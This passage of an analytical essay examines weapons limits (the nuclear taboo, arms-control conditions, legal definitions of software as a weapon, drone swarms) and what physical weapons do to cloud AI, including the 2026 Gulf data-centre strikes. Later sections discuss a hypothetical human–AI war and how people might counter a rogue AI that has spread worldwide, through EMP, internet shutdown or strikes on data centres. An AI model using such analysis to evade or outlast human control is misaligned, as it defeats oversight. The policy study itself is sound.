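The Korean War began five years later. Any atomic explosion would have been obvious, and neither North Korea nor China could have answered in kind. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 but could do little to threaten the United States. The American military chiefs still advised against using the bomb. They had few to spare, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Diplomats warned that foreign opinion would react far more strongly to an atomic attack than to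 a conventional one with the same results. When President Truman gave the impression in November 1950 that the United States was considering using atomic weapons, the British prime minister hurried to Washington. The limit was not absolute, since in April 1951 the American commander received authority to launch an atomic strike if China mounted a major air attack from outside Korea.

Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, had many more bombs and wanted to end the war. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records his suggestion to use them on the area around Kaesong, which was full of enemy troops and had become a sanctuary because of the armistice talks. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and wanted to "break down this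 false distinction". In March, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), the two men agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons had to be destroyed. Eisenhower also worried about America's allies, who feared that an atomic war with the Soviet Union would be fought on their territory.

In May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed. Tannenwald recounts that American forces would first have used mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, then hit them with atomic weapons. The plan would have broken the limits on both chemical and nuclear weapons. China accepted terms a few weeks later, and nobody carried out the plan.

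### Taboo or deterrence?

Tannenwald explains the non-use of nuclear weapons partly by a taboo, a shared belief that using them first is wrong. Deterrence cannot explain why nuclear-armed countries have held back against opponents without nuclear weapons, a puzzle Schelling also raised in his lecture. It also doesn't explain why countries without nuclear weapons have attacked nuclear-armed ones, as Argentina did in the Falklands. The attackers may have counted on the taboo to protect them.

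An article in War on the Rocks argues instead that Cold War leaders held back because a nuclear strike would clearly have led to nuclear retaliation. This explains restraint well between the United States and the Soviet Union once each could devastate the other. To explain restraint in wars against weaker countries, sceptics of the nuclear taboo need other practical reasons, such as a shortage of bombs or targets, or the risk of drawing in a larger enemy.

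Tannenwald tests for a taboo by looking at how officials argued in private. If only practical considerations mattered, they should have discussed costs, targets and escalation. If there was a taboo, they should also have mentioned it, either as an obstacle or because they thought nuclear use was simply wrong. The Korean records contain both kinds of argument. Eisenhower and Dulles are particularly good witnesses because they disliked the taboo and had no obvious reason to invent it in a secret meeting. But their words are better evidence that the taboo existed than that it prevented an attack, since they had approved a plan to break it and the war ended before they carried it out. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo prevented a casual decision to use nuclear weapons and gained time.

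The practical reasons are also hard to separate from the moral ones. Officers tended to find suitable targets in Korea if they wanted to use the bomb and none if they opposed it. American forces were badly prepared for atomic warfare on the battlefield, perhaps partly because Truman had been reluctant to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

Vietnam is a better test. The United States had plenty of warheads and targets, and McGeorge Bundy, who advised two presidents during the war, recalled that fear of nuclear retaliation had mattered very little. But officials worried that a nuclear attack could bring China into the war, so Vietnam doesn't rule out the practical explanation either.

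Opinion surveys suggest that the nuclear taboo is fairly weak among the public. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans' views on nuclear use depended mostly on whether it would be militarily useful. In experiments that Joshua Schwartz described in Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of people supported a nuclear attack even when a foreign country carried it out, and none of the targets had nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews other experiments in which support fell after people read about the disadvantages of nuclear use.

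These surveys are evidence against a taboo so strong that people cannot even consider breaking it. They are weaker evidence about what restrains a president, who has to deal with allies as well as voters. A 1950 American policy paper, quoted in Schwartz (2024), predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that more people abroad would doubt it was just. Allies continued to object after the fighting in Korea stopped. According to another State Department record, Winston Churchill opposed using atomic weapons even if the fighting there resumed, unless the allies had agreed beforehand.

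The reason for a limit affects how long it is likely to last. Goldstein's "strong default presumption" against nuclear use could rest on the belief that the weapons are wrong in themselves or that they kill too many civilians. Goddard and Larkin point out that the first belief would still rule out small, accurate nuclear weapons, while the second might permit them.

### Scharre and Lamberth's conditions

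Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control succeeds or fails depending on how desirable and how feasible it is. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible people think it is. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, kills indiscriminately or threatens the political order. Medieval popes banned the crossbow, probably in part because it let a barely trained commoner kill a knight. The ban failed because the crossbow was too useful.

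Feasibility has four main parts:

- **Clarity:** states know exactly what the rule forbids.
- **Ability to comply:** armed forces can follow the rule in practice and are unlikely to break it by accident.
- **Verification:** this may rely on formal inspections or simply on each side's own observation.
- **Number of states:** the fewer governments have to agree, the better.

The submarine rules failed mainly on the second condition, and the bombing rules on the first two. The Cold War missile treaties had complicated rules but needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. Earlier limits can also help later ones, as the old aversion to poison probably helped the ban on gas.

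Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter much less. Countries broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons even though they had no formal agreement to do so. In a later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that treaties helped states coordinate, but that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

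The conditions summarize the cases sensibly, but they are less useful for predicting new ones. Scharre and Lamberth derived them from much the same history they use to illustrate them, and had no separate measure of how horrible a weapon is. Soldiers may legally kill an enemy but not blind him with a laser, and police forces routinely use expanding bullets that armies avoid. If a ban succeeds, it is easy to decide afterwards that people found the weapon especially horrible. Several conditions also tend to change together, so the cases cannot show how much each one matters.

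None of the case studies covers the non-use of nuclear weapons in war, perhaps the most important limit. Scharre and Lamberth cover the treaties limiting the testing, number and spread of nuclear weapons, and count most of them as successes, at least for a time. They attribute the failure to abolish the weapons to their military value. But the limit on using them has held for more than eighty years, so states can refrain from using a weapon even when they consider it too valuable to give up.

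### Applying the conditions to AI

AI fits most of these conditions poorly. Armies already use it for too many purposes to accept a rule of "no AI", which Scharre and Lamberth compare to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Governments of that period had more success limiting particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. This favours limits on particular uses of AI, but many of those would resemble the rules that failed. If a rule let software choose military targets but not civilian ones, a mistaken strike might look like a deliberate breach, as the bombing of London did in 1940.

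AI is also easy to copy. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but running it takes far less, and a trained model can spread through publication, a leak or theft. Lamberth and Scharre noted in 2023 that free equivalents of two prominent OpenAI models had appeared within 15 months, and that a language model from Meta had leaked even though the company tried to restrict access. A limit might therefore need the cooperation of many governments, and perhaps of groups that no government controls. Copies on thousands of drones would also be much harder to control centrally than gas in a depot.

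Verification is difficult because a bomb with AI can look the same as one without it, and a government could pass an inspection and then install different software. An enemy probably couldn't see whether a government was following limits on AI in nuclear command. Limits may be easier to verify if, like the laser ban, they are defined by what a weapon is meant to do to people, which the enemy has some chance of observing. This would not help with a rule that a human must choose the target.

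AI also doesn't cause a distinctive injury, as gas and blinding lasers did, that would make it seem horrible, since ordinary explosives still do the damage. People may object to AI targeting because it makes mistakes, but that objection will weaken if the targeting becomes more accurate. Many armed forces also expect AI to bring a large advantage and do not yet know how large. In that respect they are more like the governments that tried gas in 1915 than those that left it unused in 1939.

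These problems arise even in wars between states that can retaliate against each other. The record is less encouraging for a human–AI war in which one side cannot retaliate. Japan used gas in China, Germany bombed Polish cities, and the Syrian government gassed its own people, all with little fear of retaliation in kind. Nuclear non-use is the major exception, but during the Korean War much of the pressure for restraint came from allies and foreign opinion. An AI side with no human allies might not fear losing anyone's support.

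## Legal texts: whether software counts as a weapon, and of which kind

Scharre and Lamberth listed clarity among their conditions for a lasting limit, and governments have tried hardest to achieve it in treaties. When Nixon added toxins to the American ban in 1970, officials disagreed about which category toxins belonged to, but they accepted that a toxin could be a weapon. Lawyers disagree about whether software can be a weapon at all, as well as about which kind it would be.

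A legal text can define a weapon by how it does damage, by what someone intends to do with it, or by how much damage it does. A nuclear missile is a weapon under all three definitions, but whether software counts as one often depends on which definition the text uses.

### Mechanism, purpose and effect

Definitions by mechanism are the easiest to apply. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives the example of domestic laws that define a firearm as something that expels a projectile "by the action of an explosive", which a police officer can check by examining the object. The names of the four weapon categories work similarly. The drone specialist Zachary Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, counts this as an advantage, because a weapon that harms people with a chemical agent is clearly a chemical weapon. But the same label covers both a criminal throwing acid and a state with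 a stockpile of nerve gas. Software is hard to classify this way because a program does damage only through the equipment it controls, such as a pump, missile or power switch.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose as well as mechanism, because a ban on every toxic chemical would close waterworks and drug factories. Its Article II, which the OPCW publishes, defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals by acting on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it was made. Every such chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against gas and domestic riot control. Under this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, chlorine is lawful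 at a waterworks but unlawful in a depot that fills gas shells. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule for germs and toxins, and also covers equipment designed to use them in war.

The criterion works well for new inventions. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, describe an experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that used AI to design drug molecules with low toxicity. Its researchers instead used the model to search for highly toxic molecules, starting from the nerve agent VX. The model produced 40,000 candidates, most of them new, and predicted that some would be more toxic than VX. The convention covers any of these that someone makes as a weapon, whereas a treaty limited to a list of named poisons would miss nearly all of them.

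Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a file of model weights is not a chemical, and it counts as chemical weapons equipment only if its makers specifically designed it for direct use with chemical munitions. A program written solely to aim gas shells might qualify, but a drug-design model would not. Reinhold and colleagues point out that a state still breaches the convention if it develops chemical weapons, with or without help from AI.

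Purpose is also hard to establish when people with very different aims could make the same request. In one example from Reinhold and colleagues' compendium, a user asks an AI system how to spread as little pesticide as possible over a field for the greatest effect. The user could be a farmer or someone planning a gas attack, and the system has no obvious way to distinguish the two.

Chlorine corrodes electronics, so a state might release it in an unstaffed data centre to ruin the servers. The state could argue that this was not chemical warfare, because the Chemical Weapons Convention permits military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity. That argument would fail if the state also meant to poison technicians. The convention's members have promised never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", so the ban would still bind them in a human–AI war, which the Geneva Protocol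 probably would not cover. On the AI side, however, the ban would protect only any people or animals, not the computers.

The best-known definition by effect dates from 1948, when a United Nations commission on conventional armaments had to decide which weapons were outside its remit. The definition, as given in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), lists atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and "any weapons developed in the future which have ...". Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed a definition without a list to the same commission. According to TIME's *ARMAMENTS*, it covered any invention that could kill people and wreck property as badly as an earthquake, flood, famine or plague.

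Software could meet Lindsay's definition more easily, since a program is plainly an invention. To meet the definition the commission adopted, it would have to be a weapon and cause destruction comparable to that of the weapons listed. That definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and its examples range from a bomb that can destroy a city to gases that may kill a few hundred people. Stealing or erasing files would not be enough, but opening the gates of a large dam above a town might be. A program that made a chemical plant release a toxic cloud might also qualify, though the attacker would then arguably have turned the plant's stock into a chemical weapon, and the existing category for chemical weapons would apply.

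Diplomats can name a category of weapon before anyone has built one. Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material, were on the 1948 list although none existed, and the UN office wrote in 1990 that there was still no known production. Governments still support the general idea. In November 2026 a Belarusian resolution against new types of weapons of mass destruction won 177 votes in a General Assembly committee, according to the Belarusian foreign ministry, as cited in SB News' *UN adopted Belarus’ resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*. Such resolutions are not binding, and a vote against new weapons of mass destruction in general does not settle whether a particular software program is one.

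### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn argues that one kind of AI weapon, the armed, fully autonomous drone swarm, plausibly already meets the 1948 definition. A swarm is a group of drones that communicate to achieve a common goal.

Kallenborn gives two reasons. The first is scale. A swarm might have 1,000, 10,000, or perhaps 100,000 drones, so it can pass any threshold set for mass destruction. As a rough baseline, Kallenborn uses 1,000 drones that each carry as much explosive as an M67 hand grenade. The second reason is that the drones cannot reliably tell a soldier with a rifle from a farmer with a rake, or a military convoy from a column of refugees. Communication between drones can make this worse, because a drone that mistakes civilian vehicles for army transports may pass the error to all the others.

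Classifying armed swarms as weapons of mass destruction would bar states from stationing them in orbit or on the seabed, because the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty restrict where states may put such weapons. Neither treaty defines the term. Kallenborn also hopes the label would lead to stronger arms control. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but China, Russia and the United States have not joined the treaty on landmines.

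The small weight of explosive involved is evidence against the baseline. An M67 holds about 180 grams of explosive, so 1,000 of the drones would carry 180 kilograms, less than half the filling of a single 2,000-pound aircraft bomb. Even 100,000 would carry only about 18 tonnes, while the Hiroshima bomb had the force of roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT. But weight understates the danger, because a drone can fly up to a person before it detonates. A thousand drones in a crowded city could well injure as many people as the chlorine did at Ypres. Kallenborn similarly ranks swarms with chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps the smallest nuclear ones, and calls for better modelling before anyone sets a threshold.

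The claim about targeting is weaker. Kallenborn calls fully autonomous swarms "inherently" unable to distinguish civilians from soldiers, but bases this on the state of target recognition in 2020. Software can improve, whereas wind will always be able to carry gas into a village. A swarm that became accurate enough would no longer resemble gas in this respect, though it might kill even more soldiers. The 1948 definition does not mention accuracy anyway.

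A drone count would also make a poor threshold in war. Kallenborn concedes that an enemy might respond to a limit of 1,000 by building a swarm of 999, but thinks it would still be useful to rule out 10,000. That is reasonable for a limit on possession, with inspections. In battle, the army under attack would have to count the drones and work out whether 1,200 were one swarm or two groups of 600. This is again Schelling's problem of distinguishing ten nuclear weapons from eleven, made harder because nobody can see the radio links between the drones.

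Critics of the term "weapons of mass destruction" say that it made Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear bombs before the 2003 invasion. Kallenborn replies by citing a 2012 survey in which only 17% of Americans favoured military intervention in Syria, but 63% favoured it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on civilians. These figures suggest that people react strongly to chemical weapons whatever officials call them, but they are not evidence that people would react the same way to many small explosions.

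### Reviews of new weapons

A new weapon may have to pass a legal review even if it belongs to no banned category. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Means are weapons and the systems used with them, and methods are ways of fighting. Starving civilians is a banned method that requires no weapon. Software can therefore come under the law of war without fitting any of the four categories.

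If Kallenborn is right about targeting, a review should catch the problem even without the new label. Where soldiers and civilians are both present, an army may not use a weapon that cannot distinguish between them, however few drones it involves.

Reinhold and colleagues expect reviews to cover software that finds and attacks targets on its own, together with its sensors and the vehicle that carries it. They find it much less clear whether reviews must cover decision-support systems, which only advise. Some lawyers would review these systems if they are integral to military decisions and make the law of war harder to apply. Others think a state must review them only if it has chosen to extend its reviews beyond weapons.

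The wider view is more convincing where the software leaves a person little to decide. One American project aimed to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. In 20 seconds, an officer can approve a recommendation but can hardly investigate it. If such software were excluded because a human formally gives the order, weapons law would not cover much of what determines who is killed.

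Unlike a shell, software may also change after its review. A program that keeps learning in the field may not behave as it did in tests. Reinhold and colleagues mention continuous monitoring or periodic new reviews as possible remedies. They also say one could argue that states should ban such learning in weapons that attack without further human input.

Article 36 does little to create shared limits between enemies. According to Reinhold and colleagues, the prevailing view is that it binds only members of the Protocol. The United States is not a member, though it reviews weapons under its own rules. Each government does its own review and need not publish the result. An enemy will therefore seldom know that a state has rejected a weapon, so it cannot respond with similar restraint.

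The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies these ideas to computer operations. Experts wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, and it has influenced governments, though it does not bind them. It treats software as a cyber weapon if someone uses, designs or intends it to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Malicious code that makes a turbine tear itself apart meets this definition, but a program that only copies secret files does not, however useful it is to an army.

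### Whether disabling a system is an attack

Much of the law that protects civilians in war applies only to "attacks". An attacker may aim only at military objectives, must take precautions, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. "Attack" in this sense is different from "armed attack", which entitles a state to use force in self-defence.

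There is fairly wide agreement with Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which defines a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or physical damage. Lawyers disagree about operations that stop a system from working without physically damaging it. Most of the manual's experts counted a loss of function as damage if the repair required new physical parts. Some also included cases where the operating system had to be reinstalled, and a few thought any loss of function was enough.

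Governments also disagree about whether disabling a service without physical damage counts as an attack. The French defence ministry said in 2019 that an operation is an attack if the target can no longer provide its service, even temporarily. Israel's deputy attorney general said in 2020 that an attack requires an expectation of physical damage. Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned in 2026 that a very narrow definition could leave civilians without protection, since a hospital network outage can harm patients even if the servers are undamaged. Even under the narrow view, an operation expected to kill or injure patients is an attack. The disagreement therefore matters most for operations that cause great disruption without foreseeable casualties, such as shutting down banks for a week.

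Zhou notes that no treaty in this field mentions data explicitly, although lawyers generally accept that the special protection of hospitals extends to their records. If an intruder deletes the weights of an army's targeting model but leaves the chips undamaged, this is not an attack on the narrow view. On the French view, it is an attack if the targeting service stops, though probably a lawful one, since the system is a military objective. If another data centre immediately takes over with an identical copy, the deletion may not be an attack even on the French view, because the service never stops. Bombing the building that houses the chips would be an attack on any view, and might be lawful if military use had made the building a military objective.

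### Four systems under three methods

To see the differences, suppose a state at war has four systems: a model that helps biologists design pathogens, a swarm of drones armed with explosives, an AI agent that can break into an enemy's power grid and switch it off, and a model that ranks possible targets for human officers.

| System | By mechanism | By purpose | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen-design model | None of the four; an organism made from its design would be biological | Lawful for medicine; using it to develop a weapon breaches the Biological Weapons Convention | None until someone releases the organism |
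| Armed drone swarm | Conventional | A weapon, but in no banned category unless built to spread gas or germs | Conventional; perhaps a weapon of mass destruction if very large |
| Grid-disabling agent | None of the four | A cyber weapon if intended to cause injury or damage | Attack if it is expected to kill or to break equipment; disputed otherwise |
| Target-ranking model | None of the four; the missile is conventional | Military, but perhaps not a weapon or means of warfare | None of its own; the missiles do the damage |

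Only the swarm fits directly into an established category, conventional weapons. Armies use conventional weapons in every war, so classifying the swarm as one gives the enemy no reason to expect restraint.

The pathogen model has the closest connection to a strong existing ban. The state does not break the Biological Weapons Convention by owning the model, even if the model could design something terrible, because the same abilities may help with vaccines. It breaks the convention when it sets out to develop a weapon. The existing category of biological weapons therefore still works once the design becomes an organism or officials order someone to make one, but it offers much less warning before then.

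Whether the grid agent is a weapon of mass destruction under the 1948 definition depends on the victim as much as on the software. A three-hour outage on a mild night may hurt nobody, but the same command, kept up for weeks in a freezing city, could kill thousands and might then be comparable in effect to a gas attack. The same program could therefore be a weapon of mass destruction in one war and not in another, and the attacker might not know in advance which it would be.

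The target-ranking model is the hardest to classify, although armies already use such software. Reinhold and colleagues describe Israel's system The Gospel, which processes surveillance data to preselect targets in Gaza. Producing target lists faster may lead to many more strikes, but each missile does the same damage as it would if an officer had drawn up the list by hand. The existing rules on attacks still apply to every strike, but none of them gives the enemy a line between war with the model and war without it.

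### Defining AI weapons by capability and behaviour

Two recent proposals start from the AI rather than from older weapons. Gupta and Reddie criticize American policy for measuring danger by computing power. A 2023 presidential order, for example, set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations for training a model. They note that Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of parameters, on small computers with about one-fourteenth the power of a leading data-centre chip. These models are far below the threshold but still help to destroy targets.

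They would instead ask what people are doing with a system and what it can already do. Under their definition, AI is weaponized if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict. It is also weaponized if it is immediately capable of these things, whatever its developers intended. Material help towards such effects counts too. A crop-monitoring model that would need extensive retraining to recognise military vehicles does not qualify, because the danger is too remote.

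All four example systems would probably count under this definition, which closes the gaps in the table but removes the distinctions between the systems. Gupta and Reddie's "asymmetric advantage" can include intelligence analysis and supply planning, which no army would stop using AI for. A general model that is good at finding software flaws would qualify because of that capability, even if its owner used it only to repair them. The definition makes more sense for Gupta and Reddie's own purpose of deciding which exports and disclosures to regulate. For that purpose, independent testers could measure whether a model can write a working attack program or propose a viable way to make a toxic molecule. Gupta and Reddie concede that developers might tune their models to such tests, and that whoever designs the tests decides which dangers count.

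Gupta and Reddie say the law of war supports their position because it judges weapons by their effects rather than their physical form. This is partly true. Article 36 reviews consider foreseeable use and its effects, but the Chemical Weapons Convention begins with a physical test, whether a chemical acts on life processes. The most successful treaties combine the two methods, and the physical part makes their categories easy to recognise.

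Kanaka Rajan's group at Harvard has proposed a narrower definition. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, single out systems that meet two criteria:

1. The system cannot work without machine learning, and this brings risks particular to AI, such as mistaking targets in unfamiliar terrain or changing its behaviour after deployment.
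2. Machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, with some autonomy, whether or not a human supervises.

The target-ranking model qualifies under the second criterion. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list command software, such as the American system Project Maven and the Israeli system Lavender, alongside armed drones. The swarm would qualify if it used machine learning to choose targets. The pathogen model would not qualify, and the grid agent probably would not, because neither selects people or vehicles for lethal attack.

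The first criterion excludes older automatic weapons. Critics of the usual American definition of autonomous weapons say it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which also attack without a further human decision. The Israeli Harpy, a flying munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, behaves predictably enough that Simmons-Edler and colleagues leave it to existing rules. Other proposed definitions are too narrow. One requires a system to expand its own abilities beyond what humans expect, which excludes almost everything armies have deployed. Disagreement over definitions has long held back talks on autonomous weapons, which reached another impasse in November 2026, as Deen reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

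The first criterion is difficult because it depends partly on how unpredictably a system behaves. If a targeting model became as predictable as the Harpy's radar seeker, its owner could argue that it no longer posed the special risks or needed special rules. The criteria are meant to trigger closer oversight by regulators, who can examine the software and its test results. An enemy could not use them to judge whether the other side had broken a limit, because a strike seldom reveals whether software chose the target.

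## Engineering estimates and the 2026 Gulf strikes: what physical weapons do to AI in the cloud

Cloud software runs on machines in a building, and an enemy can attack the building, its power supply or its staff. Goldstein claims that biological weapons cannot hurt an AI system on the cloud, and that nuclear weapons may threaten it no more than other weapons do. Engineering estimates help to test both claims, and armies first struck commercial data centres in 2026, during the war between Iran, Israel and the United States.

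### Gas and germs

Anthrax or nerve gas in a server hall would leave the servers running, at least for a while. But they would gradually fail without technicians to replace broken parts and maintain the cooling, and without other people to supply electricity, fuel and spare chips. A lingering nerve agent could also keep repair crews out of an intact building. When drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, the company warned that repairs would take at least a day, partly because it had to check that its operators would be safe. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the company's messages to customers.

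The harm that chemical and biological weapons can do to cloud-hosted AI therefore depends on how long it can keep running without people. In a war between states, this changes little, because the existing bans protect technicians along with everyone else. In a war between humans and AI, humans would have no reason to poison their own technicians, because they could ask them to switch off the power. An AI side that still needed those technicians would have a reason not to release a pathogen, even if humans could not retaliate in kind, but it would lose that reason once it could maintain its own machines.

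### Bombs and missiles

Conventional strikes remove one site at a time, so an attacker has to find and hit every site where the same software runs.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) looked for ways the United States could act quickly and alone against a hostile AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer left out conventional strikes on power stations and computing sites because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale. But when authorities know where an AI is running, Vermeer expects more limited measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, to work better than global ones.

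Conventional weapons are therefore most useful against AI that is concentrated in a few known places, as the largest models tend to be.

### Nuclear weapons and the electromagnetic pulse

Goldstein's claim about nuclear weapons is roughly right for a single data centre. A nuclear bomb would flatten the building, but a few missiles can also put it out of service, and most of the extra harm from the bomb would be to people nearby. However, no other weapon can produce an electromagnetic pulse on the scale that a nuclear weapon can.

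When a warhead explodes at high altitude, its radiation knocks electrons loose from the air, which produce a burst of electromagnetic energy over a huge area. Engineers divide the pulse into three parts. The first, E1, is very fast and can burn out electronics by inducing high voltages in wires and circuits. E2 resembles lightning. E3 is slower and can badly damage long power lines and the equipment attached to them. Vermeer focused on E1, which does the most direct harm to computers.

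At its strongest, E1 reaches about 50,000 volts per metre at ground level, and above a certain size, a bigger bomb barely strengthens the field. A conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy a small component. But servers sit indoors, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, so the same conductor inside would pick up about 50 volts. Many devices also have some protection against static shocks. Equipment connected to long cables would be more vulnerable. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real damage without setting off a pulse.

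The strongest fields also cover less ground than popular accounts suggest. The pulse reaches full strength on the ground only if the warhead explodes below an altitude of about 100 kilometres. It then covers more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, gets more than three-quarters of it. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 (15 million square kilometres divided by 100,000). The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that the next pulse depends on. These figures are rough, and Vermeer drew them largely from a 2010 study of the American power grid.

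The harm to people is easier to predict than the harm to the AI. The pulse could cripple power grids, telephone networks and the computers that humans would need to keep fighting. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover before people do. Other nuclear powers would see warheads going off over their territory, and without prior agreement they would have strong reason to interpret this as a nuclear first strike and retaliate. Vermeer assumes a threat to humanity or to the survival of the American government, and still concludes that the pulse may not be a workable option.

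This partly contradicts Goldstein's claim. Nuclear weapons could shut down electricity across a continent within minutes, and no plausible number of drones could do that. They would therefore pose a particular threat to an AI system that depends on the grid. The threat to people would be greater, because they need hospitals and clean water as well as the grid. Both sides in a human–AI war could still value nuclear restraint, but people would value it much more.

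States might still distinguish nuclear from conventional weapons even when an attack is aimed only at machines. A nuclear explosion high above the ground might kill nobody directly, but Vermeer expects other governments to treat it as a nuclear attack, much as Schelling would have predicted, because they would recognise the weapon before they could assess the damage.

### Shutting down the internet

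Vermeer compares the pulse with a global shutdown of the internet, which would not destroy any servers but might stop a hostile AI from copying itself or coordinating its copies. There are several ways to attempt it:

- **Routing.** The large network companies that form the internet's backbone tell each other which addresses they can reach. If nearly all of them withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Many of the companies are outside the United States, so Washington would need control of them all at the same moment.
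- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this the more practical target. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Cables and exchanges.** More than 1,000 exchange points and several hundred undersea cables carry traffic between networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

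Each method would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to track down the remaining copies without the internet. Each would also interrupt banking, traffic control and parts of the power system. A shutdown seems the less reckless of two poor options, because it avoids the risk of nuclear retaliation and people could reverse most of it. Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools might do better, either by competing with the hostile AI for computing power or by hunting down its copies, but calls them highly speculative.

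The paper assumes a particularly difficult enemy, one that has spread worldwide and can survive without human maintenance. Its pessimistic conclusions do not apply to an army's targeting model that runs in a handful of known buildings and needs daily attention from engineers. There is now better evidence than estimates for that case.

### The strikes of 1 March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Another drone came down near a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, nobody had used physical weapons against the public cloud before.

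404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reported that Amazon at first mentioned only "objects that struck the data center". The objects caused a fire, and the fire department cut the power, including the backup generators. Amazon later listed structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting.

The strikes severely impaired two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region. The third kept running, but some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two. One zone in Bahrain also lost power. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed because two of the three zones were lost at once.

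*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) lists some of the customers that reported outages, including three large banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank), the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and the ride-hailing service Careem. Some affected businesses had no real presence in the Middle East and had not known that their software ran through the region.

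Amazon's estimates of recovery time grew quickly. On 2 March the company expected the Bahrain repairs to take "many hours", then a few hours later revised that to "at least a day". By 3 March it was advising customers across the region to move their work to other continents. On 30 April it announced that the UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

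In September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon gave up on recovering some of the data. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the company could not recover anything stored only in one of the UAE zones, and that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain, which Iran had attacked again since the first strikes, affected several zones and exceeded what Amazon had built its services to withstand. Amazon was working on replacement equipment but gave no date.

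Most customers had nevertheless resumed work in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. The owner of a trained AI model could probably have done the same, if they could find spare chips elsewhere. Justin Copie, whose company works with Amazon, told Haranas that computing capacity for AI was already scarce.

The law can also limit the number of copies. Abuwasel points out that many governments require certain data to stay within their borders, so a customer's backup may sit in the same war zone as the original. This makes an army that cannot store its data abroad easier to disable by bombing, even if it uses the cloud.

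These strikes are good evidence of what weapons do to buildings, but weaker evidence of what they do to AI. The affected banks and shops were using ordinary cloud services, and there is no public information on whether the strikes affected any military operation. The drones showed that cheap conventional weapons can put most of a cloud region out of action for months if the attacker hits several zones together, but they did not stop customers from running the same software elsewhere.

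### Iran's reasons and the later strikes

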